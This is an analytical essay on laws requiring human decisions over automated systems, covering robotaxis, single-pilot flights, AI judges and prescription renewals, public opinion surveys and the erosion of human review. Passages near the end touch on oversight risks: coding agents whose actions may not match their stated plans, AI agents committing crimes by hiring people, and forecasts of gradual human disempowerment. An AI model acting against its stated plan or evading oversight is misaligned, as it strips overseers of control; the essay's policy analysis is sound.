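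Insurance claims avoid the problem of crash accounts, and they also favour Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. The reductions were 86% and 90% against newer human-driven cars with driver-assistance features. Waymo took part in that study, but the IIHS reached similar conclusions from different data, so it is reasonable to believe that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver in most of the places studied.

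The human average includes drivers who are drunk, texting or speeding. Britain's standard is a careful and competent driver, which is harder to beat, and none of these comparisons directly tests driverless cars against that standard. Crash rates also leave out some of the problems driverless cars cause. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of San Francisco streets during a power cut in December 2025, and another blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in Austin.

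### What regulators relied on

Regulators allowed cars to operate without a driver before this evidence existed. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and its cars covered about 74,000 miles there without a driver that year. A person driving that far in Phoenix would probably have had no police-reported crash.

California's 50,000-mile stages can't show that a car is safer than a person either. The average human rate in the IIHS study is one police-reported crash in about 250,000 miles, so a car as dangerous as the average driver would have about an 80% chance of finishing a stage without one. The stages can expose a clearly incompetent system, but for less obvious problems the state depends on the company's safety argument and on what happens after launch. The 2026 rules improve this by requiring companies to report their mileage, which should make it possible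 to calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors.

A single crash influenced California's regulators more than any crash rate did. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The car struck her, stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Within weeks, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had withheld video of the dragging, an accusation Cruise disputed. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

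IIHS researchers counted 38 fairly serious driverless crashes reported by Cruise in 2023, but they could not calculate its crash rate without its mileage. California still had good reason to act, since a company that hides what its car did can't be trusted to report its own crashes. The state shut down Cruise's fleet and let Waymo continue, rather than putting drivers back in every car, so it treated the crash as a failure by a licence-holder.

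Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association, wants regulators to rely on data from millions of miles of driving and not on "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reports. That is sensible for judging average safety, but a regulator who waited for that much data after an incident like Cruise's would expose many people to a fault that one video had already revealed.

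### Where a person must still drive

Despite good safety data, New York still allows only tests with a person monitoring the car. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting cities such as Buffalo and Albany opt into driverless pilots, for which companies would pay a $1 million fee, but she dropped the plan in February 2026. Streetsblog Empire State's *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* attributes her decision to labour unions, safety advocates and a drivers' guild backed by Uber. Waymo now funds a campaign to change legislators' minds. By June, Waymo was operating in ten other American cities, according to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026).

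Boston has no driverless taxis because Massachusetts doesn't allow them. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* that the governor's office had planned to permit them through an economic development bill, but dropped the language after talks with labour leaders, including the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers. Other proposals are still before the legislature. When unions protested in neighbouring Cambridge in October, the city's disability coordinator, Rachel Tanenhaus, disagreed, telling Boston 25 News that driverless cars are "a key to independence" for people whose disabilities affect their ability to drive, and whom human drivers sometimes turn away.

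In both states, driverless service needed new permission, so the unions only had to block a change. Drivers in California had a harder task because the state already allowed driverless cars. In 2023 its legislature passed a bill against driverless heavy trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. The DMV has since allowed the trucks on the roads.

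A proposal in Minneapolis would require self-driving cars to have a licensed driver, paid at least the minimum wage, within immediate reach of the controls at all times. Robin Wonsley, a council member, says it is about public safety and "protecting immigrant workers from losing their jobs to automation", according to Jalopnik's *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*. Waymo calls the proposal a de facto ban, and the company would have little reason to run the service if it had to pay a driver in every car. The rule might save some jobs, but it would do less for safety, because it relies on a person staying alert for rare mistakes.

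Another objection, besides safety and jobs, is that pedestrians and cyclists can't choose whether to encounter a Waymo, whereas its passengers can. Steinke (2026), in *Will Illinois lawmakers let Waymo "Move fast and break things" in Chicago?*, argues that this calls for independent oversight and public input. She also criticises an Illinois bill that would stop cities from regulating the vehicles.

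India's Motor Vehicles Act of 1988, which predates robotaxis, requires a vehicle to stay under its driver's "effective control". Ravindran and colleagues report that legal commentators read this as ruling out fully driverless cars, and that India has no law to assign liability when nobody is driving. Indian legislators would have to decide who is responsible for a car before they could sensibly allow it to run without a driver.

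### Two pilots in the cockpit

European rules require at least two pilots on commercial flights by any jet or any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Aircraft manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting, and the proposal would let airlines use fewer pilots. It could also be a step towards flying the whole journey with one pilot.

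EASA commissioned a study, led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, that used interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that one pilot in the cruise would be as safe as two. It did not show that one pilot would be more dangerous. The researchers put the burden of proof on those who want the change, and manufacturers had not given them details of some of the systems meant to help the lone pilot.

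The second pilot watches for signs that her colleague is unwell and checks his work. In one simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague had fallen ill. The second pilot can also see that her colleague is sweating or making odd decisions and ask him what is wrong, while existing sensors detect such problems less reliably. In one simulator session, the pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot came back.

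A sleeping pilot can't replace her colleague immediately. People may think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking, although the small simulator experiment found no effect on how crews performed. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the resting pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand what is happening and put on a mask. The pilot flying alone may also need the toilet, since the solo periods tested lasted two and a half hours and healthy pilots go on average a little more than two hours between visits.

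EASA's published conclusion, quoted in AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025), applies to "current cockpit design", so a new cockpit could reopen the question. An Airbus A350 has taxied, taken off and landed by itself while two pilots kept their hands near the controls, according to FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*. But the doubts raised in the study are mostly about illness, emergencies and mistakes, and a smooth automated landing doesn't resolve those.

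Pilots' unions welcomed the result. Their international federation, IFALPA, called it proof that their concerns were "real, substantiated, and now supported by science" and insisted that safety must not give way to "commercial convenience" (Aviationline, *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*). AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) says the pause followed strong union opposition. The unions have an obvious interest in keeping two pilots in the cockpit, but the researchers found the same safety weaknesses in simulators.

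### Why one rule fell and the other stands

Car crashes are common enough to count, but the most serious airliner accidents are so rare that a trial could hardly measure them. If a fatal accident happens once in five million flights, a trial with one pilot at the controls during cruise would need about 15 million flights without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that the new arrangement was no more dangerous. Regulators therefore have to reason from emergencies that pilots rehearse in simulators, and the second pilot is most useful in emergencies.

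A robotaxi company can also start small. Waymo began in one city, at low speeds, where a mistake would usually hurt a few people at most. An airline could try the idea on cargo flights first, but once passengers were aboard, one failure could kill hundreds. Badly injuring one pedestrian was enough to end Cruise's robotaxi business, so airlines have good reason to be cautious.

Corporate liability made it easier to remove the driver. An injured pedestrian is probably better off with a claim against Alphabet than against a driver who has little insurance or has fled. Airlines already pay for crashes, however many pilots are aboard, so removing one pilot would not give victims a similar benefit.

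Removing a taxi driver also saves a much larger share of the fare than removing a pilot. If a driver costs $25 an hour and makes two trips an hour, removing her saves $12.50 a trip, which may be half the fare. If leaving one relief pilot at home saves $3,000 on a flight with 300 passengers, that is $10 each, on a ticket that costs hundreds. Rutten and colleagues expected even less, because they assumed that the limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same, while airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training.

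Organised opposition helped to keep both rules, but it works best where officials have another reason to hesitate or can keep a rule by doing nothing. Rinehart notes that freight trains carry two crew members in the United States and one in European countries, which suggests that much can depend on national politics. Waymo could avoid hostile states, build a record in friendly ones and use it to argue for expansion. An airliner that crosses borders needs approval from many governments, so its maker can't easily do the same.

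Pilots' unions have lost a fight over crew size before. Many airliners once carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots, and the main American pilots' union fought to keep a third person in the cockpit. In 1981 a presidential task force found that two pilots could fly the new jets safely, and flight engineers gradually disappeared from airliners. If a future study found that one pilot could fly safely alone, the unions would probably have a much harder time defending the requirement for two.

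## Whether people accept the machine once it performs better

Even if a study showed that one pilot could fly safely alone, passengers might refuse to board. *Performance or Principle*, a 2025 survey by Friis and Riley, tested how far objections like this depend on performance. Harvard Business School AI Institute summarises it in *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. The survey asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, and each person rated ten. Participants first said whether AI should take over a job's core tasks given what it can do now. They then answered again, imagining AI that did those tasks better than people and at a much lower cost.

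With current AI, 30% of the occupations had majority support for automation, compared with 58% if AI were better and cheaper. The researchers conclude that most resistance depends on how capable people think AI is, but these figures support a weaker claim. Of the 70% of occupations that lacked majority support at first, about three-fifths still lacked it after the improvements, although support may have grown. The question also changed quality and price together, so the answers don't show which mattered more.

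Friis and Riley also measured *moral repugnance*, the belief that using AI in a job is wrong however well it performs. The seminar slides *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) explain the method. Participants rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". Each occupation's score was the average of these ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers called automation repugnant if the score was clearly above the midpoint of 4, as it was for about 12% of occupations. The blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists some of the highest and lowest scores.

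| Job | Score, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 |
| Couples' and family therapists | 5.64 |
| Judges and hearing officers in government agencies | 5.62 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
| Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
| Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| File clerks | 2.17 |

The fourth row covers officials like Nevada's referees, so the public seems to object strongly to automating their job, which Nevada planned to reduce to checking an AI's drafts. Childcare workers look after children, so we can infer little from their score about the social workers who screen reports of abuse.

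People are probably ambivalent about AI taking over doctors' jobs. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard article reposted by a Shanghai university, puts sports medicine physicians in the ambivalent group, along with bakers and nuclear reactor operators. But one speciality is weak evidence about the whole profession. Each occupation also had only about 25 ratings, so the survey is more reliable about the overall pattern than about any single job.

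Most of the jobs that people want to keep off-limits to machines involve caring for someone, leading worship or performing. People probably value a human's presence in these jobs, and requiring a person to approve decisions does little to protect that. For example, a parent who objects to a robot nursery would not be reassured if a manager approved the robot's plan for the day.

The protected jobs also tend to pay more and employ a disproportionate share of White and female workers. If legislators followed public opinion, they would therefore shield some better-paid workers and leave many worse-paid workers exposed.

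### Rating one decider or choosing between two

Earlier experiments found an objection that was harder to overcome. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, asked Americans and Canadians how acceptable it was for a person or a computer to make decisions about life, death and liberty. Each participant read about either the person or the computer. In the surgery case, a child hit by a car will probably be paralysed without an operation that has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. In the drone case, a missile might kill a terrorist but also civilians.

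| Decision | Person, 1 to 5 | Machine, 1 to 5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Drone strike, good and bad outcomes together | 3.53 | 1.90 | 1.63 |
| Surgery, and the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| Surgery, and the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |
| Surgery, with the decider's success rate stated | 2.94 | 2.49 | 0.45 |

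A good outcome made both the machine and the person more acceptable to participants, so the machine remained less acceptable than the person. The gap was smaller for surgery than for parole or a drone strike, but the stories differ in too many ways to say why. Participants also answered before most people had used a chatbot, and opinions may have changed since.

The most useful result comes from the final study, which gave participants each decision-maker's success rate. When participants chose between a doctor and a computer that both succeeded 75% of the time, only 7% chose the computer. That share was 72% when the computer succeeded 95% of the time and the doctor 75%. But when each participant rated only one of the two, raising its success rate from 75% to 95% made no detectable difference to the ratings.

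Bigman and Gray take this as a sign that the aversion is hard to overcome. That may be too strong, because the higher success rate didn't make the doctor more acceptable either. People seem to pay little attention to a success rate when they rate a single decider, human or machine. It matters to them once they can compare it with an alternative.

Friis and Riley's participants rated each job twice in a row, which invites such a comparison. Their result may therefore be a good guide to how voters will react when they read that driverless cars crash less often than human drivers do, but it is a poorer guide to how patients will feel about a hospital's AI if nobody tells them how often the hospital's doctors are wrong.

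Bigman and Gray found that people rejected the machine partly because they thought it could not really think or feel. Giving the computer an expressive voice and having it claim emotions didn't make it more acceptable. Letting a doctor make the final decision worked much better. When 100 participants chose among three arrangements for the surgery, 4 chose the computer alone, 32 the doctor alone, and 64 the doctor advised by the computer. The later survey is consistent with this, as SUFE reports about 94% support for AI that assists workers, rising only to about 96% if the AI improves.

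### Judges who barely look

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) is one of several studies of how fair people think AI judges are. It gave 1,710 Americans a story in which a man is refused a refund for a camera, denied bail or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter, depending on the version. The versions also varied in whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether there was a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy or hard to follow.

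Participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.466 points lower for fairness than the human judge's on a seven-point scale. A hearing raised ratings for both, by 0.297 points on average. An algorithm that holds a hearing and whose reasoning people can follow can seem about as fair as a judge with neither advantage. Henning and Langenbach (2026) report that giving reasons also makes public decisions seem fairer. Language models can respond to a person's arguments and give reasons, so people may find them fairer than the old risk scores.

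Participants' beliefs about the decider's accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the fairness gap than their beliefs about whether John had a voice or the judge understood him. Chen and colleagues infer that the gap may shrink once people can see that algorithms are more accurate. But participants doubted the algorithm even though the stories described it as highly accurate, in nearly the same words they used for the human judge, so public trust may lag well behind the evidence.

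A follow-up, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), tested the arrangement that most laws now require, in which a judge consults an algorithm's recommendation but keeps the final say. Its two experiments, with 7,651 participants, compared this arrangement with a human judge alone and an algorithm alone. Adding the judge closed the fairness gap. According to NJB's seminar announcement for the research, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, some participants read about a thorough review by the judge and others about a brief one. The gap closed even when the judge did very little. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people saw decisions by a judge and an AI together much as they saw decisions by a judge alone.

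This suggests that public opinion is unlikely to enforce meaningful review. If a quick review satisfies people as much as a careful one, a court or company that wants to seem fair has little reason to pay for the careful one. The researchers warn, as Green did, that nominal oversight may legitimise flawed systems.

People may be less forgiving when they learn how short a brief review can be. A study participant who reads that a judge briefly reviewed a case may imagine ten minutes. Cigna's patients sued after journalists reported that its doctors spent about a second on each denial.

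Adding a judge closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals, perhaps because people who distrust judges find a judge's involvement less reassuring. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research, describes a 2024 study by Kim and Peng in which Americans generally preferred human judges, but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did.

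People also want more than fairness from a court. *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* reports experiments in which a judicial opinion carried less moral authority the more AI had contributed to it. So even if the public still believes the procedure was fair, a judge who signs an AI's draft might lose some of the respect that makes people think a ruling is right.

### How the question changes the answer

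Surveys that sound alike can rank the same occupations differently. Fast Company's *People are most worried about AI replacing these 2 jobs* describes a study by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that asked 10,000 people in 20 countries about six occupations. They worried most about AI doctors and judges and least about AI journalists, with managers, caregivers and religious leaders in between. In Friis and Riley's survey, clergy and childcare workers scored highest, and the only kind of doctor mentioned in their university's article was in the ambivalent group.

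The two surveys measured different things. People may fear an AI doctor because a wrong diagnosis can kill them, and that fear should ease as diagnoses improve. They may find an AI priest absurd or insulting without fearing it, and better sermons wouldn't change that. If so, the worldwide worry about AI doctors is a weaker reason for a permanent rule than it seems. Judges rank high on both measures, which suggests people have both kinds of objection to replacing them.

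Wording also matters in sentencing and parole. A 2018 Pew survey cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* found that 56% of Americans considered it unacceptable to use a criminal risk score for people up for parole, and 42% considered it acceptable. People in the experiments were content for a judge to consult an algorithm, but the experiments described a judge who kept the final say, whereas Pew asked about the score itself.

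Most of these studies also used North American participants. The Brighter Side of News' *What do people think about AI replacing human jobs?* reports that concern in the 20-country study varied with culture as well as occupation, so a legislator in Japan or India can't infer from the American figures what voters there will accept.

### What people do when the choice has a price

All of this research measures *stated preference* (what people say they would want) rather than *revealed preference* (what they choose when they have to live with the result and pay for it). In several of their studies, Bigman and Gray paid participants 20 or 30 cents to judge an imaginary case, and nobody had to pay extra for a human decision.

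Surveys could understate or overstate acceptance. Someone who says in a survey that she wants a doctor may still take the cheaper option when her prescription runs out. Others may approve of automating jobs in general but change their minds when it reaches their own job, and Friis and Riley didn't ask respondents about their own jobs. In the article that SUFE reposted, Riley warns that people may be less comfortable once automation happens.

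People already take their symptoms and legal problems to chatbots, including Doctronic's free one. This shows that they value the advice, but not that they would let the program decide, because they can still ignore the answer or see a doctor. This use is closest to the arrangement that most of Bigman and Gray's participants preferred, in which the computer advises and a person decides.

Doctronic's prices come closer to a real test. A patient in Utah can renew a prescription through the AI for $4 or pay $39 for a video visit with a doctor, so the visit costs $35 more. But a doctor has approved every AI renewal so far, which means patients who choose the $4 option haven't had to give up a doctor's approval. If the pilot reaches its third phase, the state could learn a good deal by telling patients plainly that no doctor will review their renewal before it goes through, and counting how many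 pay for the visit.

Bigman and Gray's participants rated a machine's life-and-death decisions far below a human driver's, yet robotaxi passengers have already accepted such decisions from a machine. Those passengers chose to ride, however, and the company's figures don't include people who would never get into a robotaxi.

People have rejected the machine in other real choices too. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator has had a slow start, which may be one example, though both sides of a dispute must agree to use it. A clearer example is Flint, where residents pressed the city to drop its pipe-finding program even though the program had the better record. Perhaps few of them ever saw its results compared with those of the method that replaced it.

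### Deciding and being answerable

People who say they want a human judge may want a person to weigh the case and choose the result, or they may want someone to be accountable for the result, whoever or whatever produced it. In the experiments, a judge who keeps the final say presumably provides both, and an algorithm deciding alone provides neither, so the comparison can't show whether people miss the human judgment or the accountability.

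Researchers would need two more versions of John's case to separate the two wishes. In one, an algorithm sets his bail, but a named official must publicly defend the result and can be fired if it was wrong. In the other, a judge decides after careful thought, but nobody can question or punish her. If participants preferred the first version, accountability would matter more to them than a human decision.

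The existing results give only hints. The finding that a brief review is enough could mean that people want someone answerable, since a signature identifies that person even if she hardly read the file. Or people may simply believe that any judge would notice an outrageous result, in which case they are relying on her to catch errors and overestimating how well she does it. Bigman and Gray found that people want a decider who can think and feel, which suggests instead that they want a person to decide. The mock jurors who blamed a radiologist more for overriding a correct AI were judging someone answerable, but they seem to have wanted her to follow the machine.

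The difference matters for the design of the law. Britain's rules for self-driving cars make a company answer for how the car drives, and Utah's draft would let patients sue whoever controls a clinical AI. Such rules would largely satisfy people who want someone to be answerable, although a company can't go to prison and may not seem like a "someone" to them. But they wouldn't satisfy a defendant who wants a human to decide how long he spends in jail.

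## What the cases share, where they differ, and why some rules give way

Human-decision requirements have moved in different directions since 2024, and better AI explains only some of the movement.

| Case | What the rule fixes | What the person does in practice | Direction since 2024 | Likely drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription renewals, Utah | Who may act | Approves each renewal for now | Looser, by contract | Cost, access, attracting companies |
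| Insurance denials | Who decides | Signs, sometimes within seconds | Stricter on paper | Press investigations, lawsuits |
| Criminal sentencing | Who decides | Reads the file and often departs from the score | Little change | Judges' habits, the purposes of punishment |
| Court judgments | Who decides | Writes the ruling or checks a draft | New limits, with room for AI support | Invented citations, backlog |
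| Arbitration | Who decides | Edits or approves an AI's draft | Looser where both parties agree | Cost and speed |
| Child welfare | Who decides | Screens reports with a score; a judge rules on removal | Mixed | Doubts about accuracy, heavy caseloads |
| Military strikes | Who answers for the result | Picks targets or approves a program's picks | Looser in plans, unclear in practice | Jamming, rival armies, cheap drones |
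| Automated decisions, Europe | Who decides | Steps in mainly when someone objects | Looser in Britain, unsettled in the EU | Cost and competitiveness |
| Dismissals, California | Who decides | Will have to corroborate the software's result | Stricter from July 2027 | Unions |
| Taxis | Who controls the machine | Helps stuck cars from a distance | Looser in many places | Savings, company liability, safety record |
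| Airliners | Who controls the machine | Flies, and watches a colleague | No change | Safety study, pilots' unions |

The accuracy of software is a poor guide to whether rules will tighten or loosen. Cigna's program was very crude, yet states responded to such programs by protecting the doctor's role. Britain loosened its rules without requiring companies to show that their software makes good decisions.

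The differences seem to depend more on who wants the machine's decision. Patients request refills, passengers hail taxis and companies choose their arbitrator, so a looser rule gives them something they asked for. When an insurer refuses a claim or an employer dismisses a worker, the organisation saves money at someone else's expense, and legislators have added requirements. Military strikes and British lending don't fit this pattern. Nobody consents to a strike, and Britain has made it easier for lenders to refuse applicants automatically. Perhaps the people who stand to lose in these cases have less political influence, since foreign civilians can't vote and a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved.

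### How a rule loses force

A temporary waiver lets officials suspend a rule without asking the legislature to repeal it. Utah's contract with Doctronic has an end date, but more organisations now have a stake in the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists another company, Legion, among the pilots and reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. By January, Doctronic's founders were talking to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review).

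Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, suggested that the agency might defer to the states on AI prescribing, as it has on medical marijuana. Marijuana businesses spread across much of the country while the federal ban stayed in place, so a practice can become common without a change in federal law. The product can also change during a waiver. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* cites Michelle Mello's warning about "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a system with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. One advantage of a waiver is that officials have to decide whether to renew it, and by then they should have some results.

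Officials can also keep a rule's wording but change what satisfies it. Under the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", a commander already needs to choose only where and when a weapon may attack. As weapons improve, commanders could make these choices earlier and for larger areas under the same wording.

Cigna's batch denials are the clearest case of approval without review, and lack of time explains most of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points to a slower cause that Bauer also raised, which is that people who supervise a machine lose their skills. Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. People who approve one request after another also develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely. For example, programmers who supervise coding agents often trust the agent's stated plan to match what it will do. Companies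 may then train the next system on these careless approvals.

Much of this evidence comes from programmers and people writing essays, and some of it is preliminary, so it may not apply to doctors or judges. If it does, a rule could work well in its first year, when reviewers still remember doing the job themselves, and fail in its tenth, even if the law hasn't changed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and designing software that makes them stop and think. All of these take time, so automation saves less.

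People can also agree to settle a dispute outside court, as companies do when they choose an AI-assisted arbitrator. The rule that only a judge may decide a lawsuit stays as strict as before but applies to fewer disputes. If companies wrote AI arbitration into their standard contracts, software could settle most of a country's commercial disputes even if the country permanently banned AI judges.

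Britain's law on self-driving cars makes a company answer for how the car drives, which removes one of the main reasons for having a driver. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a paper about AI agents that commit crimes by hiring people, Krook (2026) describes the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to a harm that no individual is clearly responsible. A legislature that names one company in advance spares victims from having to work out who is responsible. Krook reads Matthias as saying that society must either ban a learning machine or accept that nobody is responsible for what it does. The British law offers a third option when money is an adequate remedy.

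Voters have more control over some of these changes than over others. Parliament had to vote to excuse the person in the driving seat, and Utah published its contract with Doctronic. Cigna didn't need anyone's permission to shorten its doctors' reviews, and the public learned about it from journalists.

### What makes a rule stronger

Scandals lead to action, but the action doesn't always protect the human role. State legislatures have been reserving insurance decisions for people since the reports about Cigna and naviHealth, and Rinehart counts seven states that passed such laws in the past year. The reports were about doctors who barely reviewed claims, so the obvious remedy was to demand better review. After the Cruise crash, California acted against the company but didn't bring back human drivers.

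Organised professions have had less success reversing a change than drivers' groups had blocking one in New York and Massachusetts. In July, Utah's Medical Licensing Board still wanted the state's AI prescription pilot halted (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*), but in October the state announced three more pilots.

National support for the board hasn't changed this. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* quotes John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, as saying that without physician input AI "poses serious risks to patients and physicians alike". A sceptic could take the word "physicians" as a sign of self-interest, though Whyte may have been thinking of lawsuits rather than lost income.

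Courts strengthen a rule most when they make the company prove that its review was real, because the company holds the records. The Amsterdam court did this with Uber. Courts can also stop companies from avoiding a rule by redefining its terms, as the EU Court of Justice did in the SCHUFA case. But courts are slow, and an insurer can issue many thousands of denials before a judge rules on the first.

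Liability helps when it falls on whoever sets the reviewer's workload. A hospital that pays for missed errors has a reason to give its doctors time to find them. If only the doctor pays, the hospital can keep the same schedule. She may then protect herself by agreeing with the machine, and the experiments with mock jurors suggest this would often be sensible.

### How a rule can hold while the work disappears

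Suppose the law says that only a licensed professional may approve a certain kind of application, and each application takes 60 minutes to review. One professional can decide eight in an eight-hour day, so 100 professionals can decide 800. An AI system then prepares the applications so well that each review takes only 6 minutes, and one professional can decide 80 a day. If there are still 800 applications a day, ten professionals can do the work that used to take 100.

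A person still approves every application, so the rule has completely blocked full substitution. But human labour per case has fallen by 90%.

The job also becomes riskier for the ten who remain. If 1% of approved applications contain a mistake, each professional used to sign a mistaken one about every twelve working days. At the same error rate, she now signs about four a week. If the law holds her personally responsible for each mistake, she can be blamed ten times as often, and she has a tenth of the time to check each application.

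The number of professionals needed is 100 multiplied by the growth in cases and by the share of the original 60 minutes that each case still takes.

| Time per case | Fall in labour per case | Staff needed, same number of cases | Staff needed, twice as many cases | Growth in cases that keeps all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 90% | 10 | 20 | Tenfold |
| 20 minutes | 67% | 33 | 67 | Threefold |
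| 30 minutes | 50% | 50 | 100 | Twofold |

A required minimum review time of 20 minutes would therefore keep about 33 professionals employed instead of ten, and a better AI couldn't reduce that number. Without the minimum, an AI that left only three minutes of review would cut the ten jobs to five. The minimum also raises the cost of each case. At $120 an hour, a professional's work costs $40 for 20 minutes, compared with $12 for 6.

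A legislature can require a reviewer to spend 20 minutes on a file more easily than it can require attention. A bored reviewer may read the file for two minutes and do something else for the other eighteen. Even so, a minimum would prevent the worst abuses, because nobody could deny fifty claims in ten seconds.

Growing demand can protect jobs without any minimum, since lower prices attract more cases. Demand for prescription renewals could hardly grow tenfold, because the number of patients on long-term drugs limits it. Demand for scans or legal advice could grow much more, since many people now go without them. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology. According to the British magazine Prospect, it has 55% more radiologists than it did nine years earlier, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, said people should stop training them.

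This is one successful hospital, which might have hired radiologists anyway. AI also probably saved its radiologists much less than 90% of their time. If it saved them 20% of the time on each scan, a 55% larger staff could read about 94% more scans. If it saved them 90%, the same larger staff could read more than fifteen times as many scans as before, and the hospital would be unlikely to find that many patients.

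### Two forecasts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect institutions to slow AI down and people to stay in control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products from them and getting people to use those products. Progress can be fast at the first stage but slow at the last, because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity, since owners first had to redesign them around production lines.

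They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of software to predict what people will do, including criminal risk scores and child-welfare tools. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main premise is that companies will want to control their AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Companies sometimes cut corners on safety when other people suffer the consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that regulation can shift those consequences onto the companies. They cite American steamboats and meatpacking as industries where such races to the bottom occurred. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

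In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to prevail over institutions. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. A government funded by taxes on workers has to keep them productive, and one that relies on human soldiers has to worry that they will refuse an order. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, this dependence weakens. Companies that insist on strict human oversight lose to those that don't, and states fear falling behind other states.

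People could then lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. For example, elections might continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses in one area to cause losses in others, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on changing laws and public opinion.

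Both forecasts are pessimistic about rules that require a person to approve every decision. Narayanan and Kapoor think such approval usually becomes rubber-stamping or loses out to a less safe competitor. Kulveit and colleagues expect laws that mandate human oversight to be mostly "stopgaps", because the more value a law sacrifices, the more reason companies have to get around it.

They disagree about what comes afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control through audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs, and they predict that more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can supervise such fast and complex work, though they think stopgaps could be important steps towards something sturdier.

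### Replies to the forecasts

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the comparison with earlier technologies. When machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work, and it is unclear what they would move to if machines took over that as well. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people would supervise the machines. But supervision can employ far fewer people, as the worked example shows, and Mitchell and colleagues give reasons to doubt that people would stay good at it.

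Some of the essay's evidence on adoption is also old. It relies on an August 2024 survey, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that generative AI assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The systems have improved a great deal since then.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the opposing forecast, points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for a decade, legislators would have time to catch up.

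In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that people can lose it at one level and keep it at a higher one. A state that no longer has a doctor approve each refill can still control prescribing, as long as officials can see how patients are doing, decide what to change and change it. This argument could also answer Kulveit and colleagues.

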